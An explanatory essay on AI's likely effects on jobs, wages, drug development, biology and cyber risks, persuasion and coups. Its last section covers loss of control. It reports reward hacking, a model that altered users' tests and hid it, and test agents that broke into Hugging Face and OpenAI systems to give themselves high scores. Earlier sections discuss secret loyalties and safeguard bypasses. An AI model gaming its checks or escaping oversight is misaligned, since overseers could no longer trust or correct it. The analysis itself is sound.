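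AI can increase coding without a matching increase in useful software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Weak links could explain why releases rose less than coding. If coding were about 36% of the work behind a release, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work were one half, 2.8 times as much coding would produce 1.3 times as many releases. Downloads also depend on demand for more apps.

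The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from Stanford, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, a large payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. In August 2026, they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Junior staff may be more vulnerable because they do more of the routine, clearly described work that AI does well, while older colleagues know things that nobody has written down.

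Other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The Stanford researchers' original 2025 study dealt with part of this by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month, so a company that cut all junior hiring equally would not distort the result. But a company short of money might cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, and some employers may be hiring fewer juniors before AI can replace them, because they expect that it will.

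If junior hiring recovered when interest rates fell, that would suggest high rates had been holding it back, but the Federal Reserve is currently raising them. AI probably caused part of the gap, since it is largest where AI is most useful, but the size of that part is unknown. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that even the most robust early findings are weak signals, because past technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

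### How quickly will companies adopt it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, think the economic effects will take decades even if AI keeps improving. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow spread of those products through the economy. Hospitals and banks have to show that a system is safe before they rely on it, people have to learn when to trust it, and managers have to reorganise work around it.

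Their favourite precedent is electricity. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little from replacing that engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which often meant waiting for the old building to wear out. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quoted the historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations, and about half by 1920.

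In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. These figures are hard to interpret because a company that drafts a few letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI agents. The share of workers affected could also be higher or lower than the share of businesses, because large companies employ far more people than small ones.

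AI might spread faster than electricity because it can help with its own adoption. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, and it can train the staff. Companies also didn't have to rebuild their offices to start using chatbots. A more capable AI would need less reorganisation too, since a company could give it an account and a manager, as it would a new remote employee.

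New companies could also take customers from those that are slow to adopt AI. He and colleagues found larger gains in newer code, which suggests that businesses without old systems will benefit first. Newcomers would still need time in industries that require a licence, a hospital or a long-established reputation.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about medicine, government and anything else with a long approval process. Their argument is much weaker for software, advertising or customer service, where mistakes are less serious and a rival can start next month. He and colleagues' company took most of a year to reach its target, even with unlimited tools and an order from senior management. That is slow compared with AI research, but much faster than the adoption of electric motors.

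### Who gains when labour is no longer scarce?

About two-thirds of US income now goes to people for their work. If machines can do nearly everything, this share will probably fall, but wages could still rise because output would be so much larger. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 65% to 10%, total wages would rise by 54%. If the share fell to 5% instead, total wages would fall by 23%.

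Trammell and Korinek describe how machines could raise or lower wages. If machines are better than people at some jobs and worse at others, people can specialise in what they do relatively well, and plentiful machines make that work more valuable. If machines can do every job as well as people, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs. Robots could also draw investment away from equipment for human workers, if a builder earns more from buying a robot than from buying a worker a better crane. And if land is scarce, people would have to compete with machines for it.

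In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run split of income between workers and the owners of machines depends on whether machines can do every task. If they can, almost all income goes to the owners. If people must always do a small share of essential tasks, those tasks become so scarce and valuable that almost all income goes to workers. The two outcomes look almost identical for decades, so we can't tell from today's income figures which one is coming.

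Some demand for human labor might survive full automation. Americans still spend money on horses and sailing boats, long after cars and motorboats replaced them. Anton Korinek suggests that people may go on paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services. This demand seems unlikely to support billions of workers, though it conceivably could in a very rich society.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared gradual automation with two scenarios in which AI becomes able to do all work within five or 20 years. Under gradual automation, growth was steady and wages rose. In the other two scenarios, output grew more than tenfold but wages collapsed, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

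Most people would then depend on what they own or what the government gives them. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the richest tenth of Americans held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2025, and that the median economist expects them to hold 80% by 2050 in the scenario of rapid AI progress. With an 80% share, if all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, the average person in the top tenth would receive 36 times as much before taxes as the average person in the rest of the population.

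There would be plenty of money to compensate those who lost out. In the rapid scenario, the experts in Karger and colleagues' study expect AI to eliminate about 10 million US jobs by 2050. The economy would be about $11 trillion a year larger than economists otherwise expect, or over $1 million a year for each lost job. The difficulty would be getting the owners of that income to share it, especially since governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages.

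The experts in the survey strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense as long as some kinds of human labour stay scarce. If none do, retrained workers will compete with machines in their new jobs too, and a basic income or owning a share of the machines would help them more.

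## What could they do for science and health?

Growth and wages are a poor guide to what AI could do for health, because preventing a retired person's heart attack adds little to GDP. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the boldest case for the health benefits, predicting that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He imagines many such systems working together, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and directing experiments as well as analysing data. Results from 2026 can test some of the reasoning behind a forecast about such systems, but they can't refute the forecast itself.

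### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks people should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. More intelligence may help little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

Amodei himself lists several limits. Cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months, however intelligent the researcher is. Good data are scarce, because thousands of other things happen in a cell alongside the one a biologist wants to measure. The body is so complex that it's hard to change one part predictably. Laws, trial rules and bureaucracy slow things down further, and nothing can get around the laws of physics. He expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of the other limits, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace some animal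 experiments.

He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene editor. He thinks far more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue many at once.

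Amodei's figure of 50 to 100 years of progress comes from five to ten years at ten times the usual rate. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time.

The history of CRISPR supports only part of this argument. Biologists worked out in 2005 that the DNA between CRISPR's repeats matched viruses, once they had enough viral genomes for comparison. Even a cleverer biologist would have lacked that data in 1990. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene editor in 2012, but regulators didn't approve the first medicine that uses it, for sickle cell disease, until late 2023. Better ideas would have done little to shorten most of those 11 years.

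### One drug, from idea to patient

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target in the body and find a compound that acts on it. They test the compound in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

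Successful drugs in 2011–2020 took about 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The three phases took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the review took 1.3.

The length of the earlier stages is harder to estimate. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 5.1 years between a company's first financing and its first trial. It covered only nine companies, and some had started trials before they raised any money. The table is based on the assumption that discovery and laboratory work each take about half of the 5.1 years.

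| Years spent on | Typical drug | Discovery takes no time | Discovery and laboratory work take no time | A very fast drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal work | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Trials | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Approval | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15.6 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |

If discovery were instant, the path would be only 16% shorter. Even if laboratory work also took no time, the path would be only a third shorter, and that is impossible as long as the work includes tests that animals have to live through.

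Shorter trials would help much more. The 2.9 years in the last column comes from the development times that *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug. The half-year review is the median for the cancer drugs in *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*. The year of laboratory work is a guess.

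Adagrasib received accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. This route saves about three years on average, but patients start taking the drug before anyone knows how much it helps.

AI could also help companies pick the right patients for clinical trials. Cancer drugs developed for patients with particular biological features spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. But that comparison wasn't an experiment, and the difference may arise because drugs with a well-understood target work better.

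A drug that works very well needs a much smaller trial. Suppose half of patients die within a year without the drug. If the drug lowers that to 45%, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it lowers deaths to 25%, they need only about 55. Amodei uses this point to argue that trials needn't delay his compressed century. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months.

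But a smaller trial still has to last long enough to observe the disease. Generate Biomedicines (2026) is testing an asthma antibody in two phase III trials that count patients' attacks over 52 weeks, and no amount of intelligence can shorten that year of observation to a month. Trials also need many patients to detect rare harms. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

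Eliminating the regulator's review would save only 8% of the typical total time. Most of the delay that regulation causes comes from the evidence regulators require. For example, faster review would not have won approval for the cancer drug ivonescimab. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it in November 2026 because its phase III trial had not shown that patients lived longer, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

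Amodei could therefore be right about discoveries and wrong about when patients benefit from them. A drug AI discovered in 2033 would reach patients in about 2046 at the typical pace, or 2037 at the very fast one.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Companies use "AI-designed" for different achievements. Generate Biomedicines used AI to engineer its asthma antibody, GB-0895, but an approved drug already acts on the same target. The main improvement is that patients might need only two injections a year. The company reports that a single dose lowered markers of inflammation for at least six months in its phase I trial. The phase III trials will test whether patients have fewer asthma attacks.

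AI did more for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico's software suggested both the target and the molecule, and people made the drug and ran the trials. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients.

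Smaller companies that rely heavily on AI move 45% of their drugs past phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. If the difference is real, these companies need an average of 2.2 candidates to get one drug through phase II, instead of 3.4. PYMNTS warns that the data are limited. If the 45% came from, say, nine successes in 20 trials, a group with the usual 29% success rate would do at least as well by luck about 9% of the time. AI companies may also have chosen easier targets.

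Investors haven't waited for better evidence. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people.

General-purpose models can now do some of the design work. Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a target, for 15 target proteins, and it succeeded for 14, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. In one set-up, about 27% of the designs from a preview of Mythos worked. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical in the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so the evidence that they bind is fairly good. But a binder is only a possible starting point for a drug, and those tests still take weeks.

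### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic made the larger claim that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Those scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for unfamiliar systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals, much as in CRISPR. The instructions never mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů*. The agent measured the gaps, checked the scientific literature and wrote a report. Anthropic named the system ART.

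People did all the laboratory work. They put the repeats into *E. coli* and confirmed that the bacteria made short RNA molecules from them, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, or that ART can edit genes. ART also lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. The enzyme was already known, as Goel (2026) notes in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, so Anthropic's claim to novelty depends on the repeats and a neighbouring gene.

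Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. He says in NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* that his team had been studying the system for years. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he couldn't prove it. Information about his research might have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that human experts guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to NDTV, Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and there is no established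 evidence that it used his unpublished work.

Claude's search is still impressive if the two groups found the pattern independently, even though Mestre found it first. But if his drafts reached the model, the agents may have recalled part of the answer. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything. His other explanation is harder to test. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the Anthropic paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, who would have known where to look.

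Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. That is a small part of the 15 years it takes to develop a medicine, but a company can run hundreds of searches at once. This would give it far more leads than its scientists could test.

### Automated laboratories

Robots could test more of those leads, but Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks they aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, according to Scripps News. Robots are better suited to repeating a standard procedure thousands of times. Anthropic is working on ways for agents to operate laboratory equipment safely, but people still carry out all its experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

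Automated research can still produce wrong results. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. People chose the targets using computer predictions, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. Outside chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots could make samples quickly, but the software wasn't good enough at recognising what they had made. Chemists have no way to identify a powder that is as reliable as using Lean to check an AI's mathematical proof.

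### Who would benefit?

Even a small part of what Amodei predicts would matter a great deal. According to the World Health Organization, cardiovascular disease kills nearly 20 million people a year and cancer nearly 10 million. Preventing one in 20 of those deaths would save about 1.5 million people a year, more than tuberculosis kills. This is why some people think delaying AI would itself lead to many deaths.

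Tuberculosis still kills about 1.2 million people a year, although drugs that usually cure it have existed for decades. Malaria, which is also treatable, kills about 600,000. Many of these patients need a diagnosis, a clinic or a steady supply of existing drugs more than a new discovery.

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting new treatments to people once they exist. That record is better in rich countries than in poor ones. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the six million people in poorer countries who needed them were getting them. The first CRISPR medicine costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States. Amodei accepts that sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort.

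Cheaper discovery could encourage companies to work on diseases of the poor, but probably not by much. The companies in the start-up study raised, on average, less than a quarter of their capital before phase I. Even if a company got a malaria drug from AI for free, it would still have to pay for the trials, and most patients could not afford a price that covered that cost.

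## What harm could people do with them?

Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, so many of the delays that slow medicine would not slow an attack. The damage depends partly on how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, which of them can get it, and whether defenders gain as much. The answers are quite different for biology, computer security and politics.

### Biological weapons

The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

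Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably.

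So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial gives little evidence about whether AI helps people complete it. Experts and superforecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time.

A lack of hands-on skill seems to have been a large part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical work carefully. Models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't recognise.

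AI helps much more with planning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared non-experts using AI with non-experts using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that those with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. This is compatible with the trial's results, since someone with a good plan can still ruin the experiment.

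The models in the trial are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The main newer evidence is developers' assessments of their own systems. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement.

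Anthropic's warning concerns a different kind of attacker from the students in the trial. A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so expert advice may be what it lacks. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about novices but provides almost no evidence about professionals.

Even a modest effect could matter, because the worst attacks would be very deadly. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that killed 10 million people. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplied it by 2.62, the top of the interval, it would add about 16,000. Nobody knows the actual starting chance, and a trial of novices can't measure it.

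### Attacks on computers

People don't need a laboratory to attack a computer network. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' 80% time horizons on security tasks were doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. It is unclear by how much, because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

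AISI also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. Taking over one of them requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also took over a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Neither network had anyone defending it.

In December 2026, AISI reported results from a much tougher network, with security software and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI spent five months building the test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The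 Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the result does not show that Astra could break into a well-run bank. But many organisations are less careful than a bank. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

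OpenAI had reached a similar view of Astra in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has some interest in advertising how powerful its product is, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and AISI's later results support OpenAI's judgement.

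Real attackers are using AI as well. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October, and some of its digital tools were still offline four weeks later (Associated Press, *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, 2026). In late November, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its system for issuing export permits. Britain's prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pensions services offline (WXXI News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026).

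These cases are hard to assess because the public accounts give few details of what AI did. Canada has not named the attackers or said whether they stole anything, but it says that many of the flaws and techniques were already well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. The attackers in the European case reportedly used a freely available tool (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use the same tool. So far, AI seems to have given attackers more speed and reach, even without the most advanced model.

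### Can defenders repair flaws fast enough?

Defenders can use the same models to search for the same flaws, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before it sells the product, and once it has repaired a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it again. In the long run, AI might make well-maintained software very hard to break into.

Attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is repaired, and repairs take time. Someone has to write the repair, check that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every machine. Suppose a company has 1,000 vulnerable machines and repairs half of the remaining ones each week. If attackers need four weeks to exploit the flaw, they will find about 63 machines still vulnerable, but if AI cuts their preparation to one day, they will find about 906.

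If the company repaired half of the remaining machines every day, 500 would still be open after one day and eight after a week. This is why the NCSC now tells organisations to install repairs within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't repair. A large bank can probably do this, but it is much harder for a small hospital whose equipment depends on software that its maker no longer updates.

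Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best models. OpenAI at first offered Astra's most advanced security functions only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also monitor users and can ban them. In 2025, AISI's testers needed hours instead of minutes to find a general way around newer models' safeguards, but they could still bypass every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

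Open-weight models lack much of this protection because anyone can download them and run them privately. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or take the copies back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models it tested in 2026 matched the security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

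If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, an equally capable open model will appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects one in 2027. It could take longer, because AISI's comparison doesn't show whether open developers can match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts. But an attacker with a one-in-ten chance against each of 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

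Access controls on closed models therefore give defenders a few months, and their value depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time. Controls that are too strict waste some of it by slowing down the defenders they are meant to protect. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at launch.

AISI warns against applying its estimate of the lag to other capabilities. In biology, a head start of a few months would also help less, because developing a vaccine takes longer than fixing software, and researchers may not know which disease to prepare for.

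### Persuasion

AI can also affect what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

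In another experiment, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing which claims were false. Unless the developer prevented it, a dishonest campaign could therefore let its AI make things up and lose little by doing so.

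Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign could repeat the conversations or hold them just before a vote. A typical conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, so a million of them would keep about 130 canvassers busy full time for a year. AI could easily supply that labour, but the campaign would still need a million busy voters to take part, and the participants in the experiments were paid.

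Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments might have better systems than their opponents. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that supply the models could decide which positions people can use them to argue for. Cheap and widely available persuasion might instead spread influence, by helping small charities and local activists compete with organisations that can afford professionals.

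### Power without cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how AI could remove the need to persuade people to cooperate. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and engineers to keep essential systems running, and they can't govern if enough of these people refuse. If AI did these jobs, people could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to do them.

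Suppose a government stops functioning when 30% of its staff refuse to work. Someone planning to seize power must persuade, pay or frighten more than 70% of them. If AI does 80% of the work and obeys the plotter, all the human staff could walk out and the government would keep functioning, because it would lose only 20% of its labour.

The plotter could openly have AI systems built to obey one leader instead of the law. Someone with access to the training process could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help that person. If an army used the same model everywhere, one secret loyalty could affect all of it. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. The research feedback loop makes this more plausible, since a company could use a much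 better model internally for months before others had anything like it.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument, describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely to attempt such a coup, and says one could happen even in an established democracy. Nobody is known to have tried. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, so today's systems provide little direct evidence for or against it. But the safeguards would have to be in place before such AI exists, because a ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could refuse to introduce them.

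Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, have their models audited for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought equally from three suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's model would affect about a third of the army's systems instead of all of them.

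Sharing the best systems conflicts with keeping dangerous skills away from attackers. When OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced functions to a few testers, it makes a criminal attack less likely but leaves more power with OpenAI and the people it chooses. A reasonable compromise would be to give access to courts, legislatures, rival agencies and independent auditors, but not to everyone. That would not help if these bodies all answered to the same leader.

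A commenter on a forum version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use people to control that AI. Such a coup would therefore also make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves.

### Do bottlenecks outside AI still protect people?

Sceptics can point out that an attacker needs more than intelligence. Nearly all the novices in the biology trial failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Campaigns have to get people to listen, and a plotter without robots still needs soldiers. Today's damage also seems limited. Canada, for example, restored its export-permit system within three days.

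This argument is strongest for novices in biology, where the trial directly supports it. It is weaker for trained groups, which already have the practical skills. Controls on dangerous materials would still hinder these groups, however good the AI gets.

The argument is much less reassuring for computer attacks. An attacker needs little beyond a computer, an internet connection and some money, and models have already taken over a network that AISI designed to resist them. The remaining protection is mostly the defenders' skill, which varies enormously between organisations. A three-day outage could kill people if it cut off a hospital's records, whereas losing export permits for that long is a nuisance.

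The need for soldiers will probably protect people from coups for some years, since armies rely on physical work that robots can't yet do. But a plotter might not have to replace a whole army. As in the economics of automation, the jobs that machines can't do become more important, and the people who do them gain bargaining power. A coup remains difficult if those jobs take a million people with different loyalties, but a ruler might be able to choose all of them personally if there are only a few hundred.

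## Could the systems escape human control?

Anyone who used AI to seize power would depend on it to obey, just as a company does when it uses AI for ordinary work. Developers can't yet guarantee that AI will obey. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that developers could soon lose control altogether.

Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

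If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He has no quantitative model to support these statements, and says any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

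### From high scores to a takeover

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour produced a high score, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose one programming agent writes code that works, while another does whatever gets its code marked as working. As long as the tests are thorough, the two behave identically, so training does not favour the first. They differ only when there is an easier way to get the mark, such as changing the test. Researchers call taking such a shortcut reward hacking, and Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares it to a pupil getting hold of the answers instead of learning the material.

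Current models do this fairly often, and some hide it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Persuasion about users who caught a model changing their tests. He said the model admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid the change.

Penalties may not solve the problem. Suppose an agent earns one point for passing a task. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and cheating passes unless a checker catches it. If the developer deducts one point for each cheat caught, cheating scores higher on average whenever the checker catches fewer than 35% of cheats. Deducting five points helps by lowering that threshold to about 12%, but it also triples what the agent gains by making a cheat slightly harder to notice. Cheating also has a larger advantage on harder tasks. If honest work passes only 5% of the time, cheating scores higher under the one-point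 penalty even when the checker catches nearly half of all cheats.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' computer security skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Within a week, the agents had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

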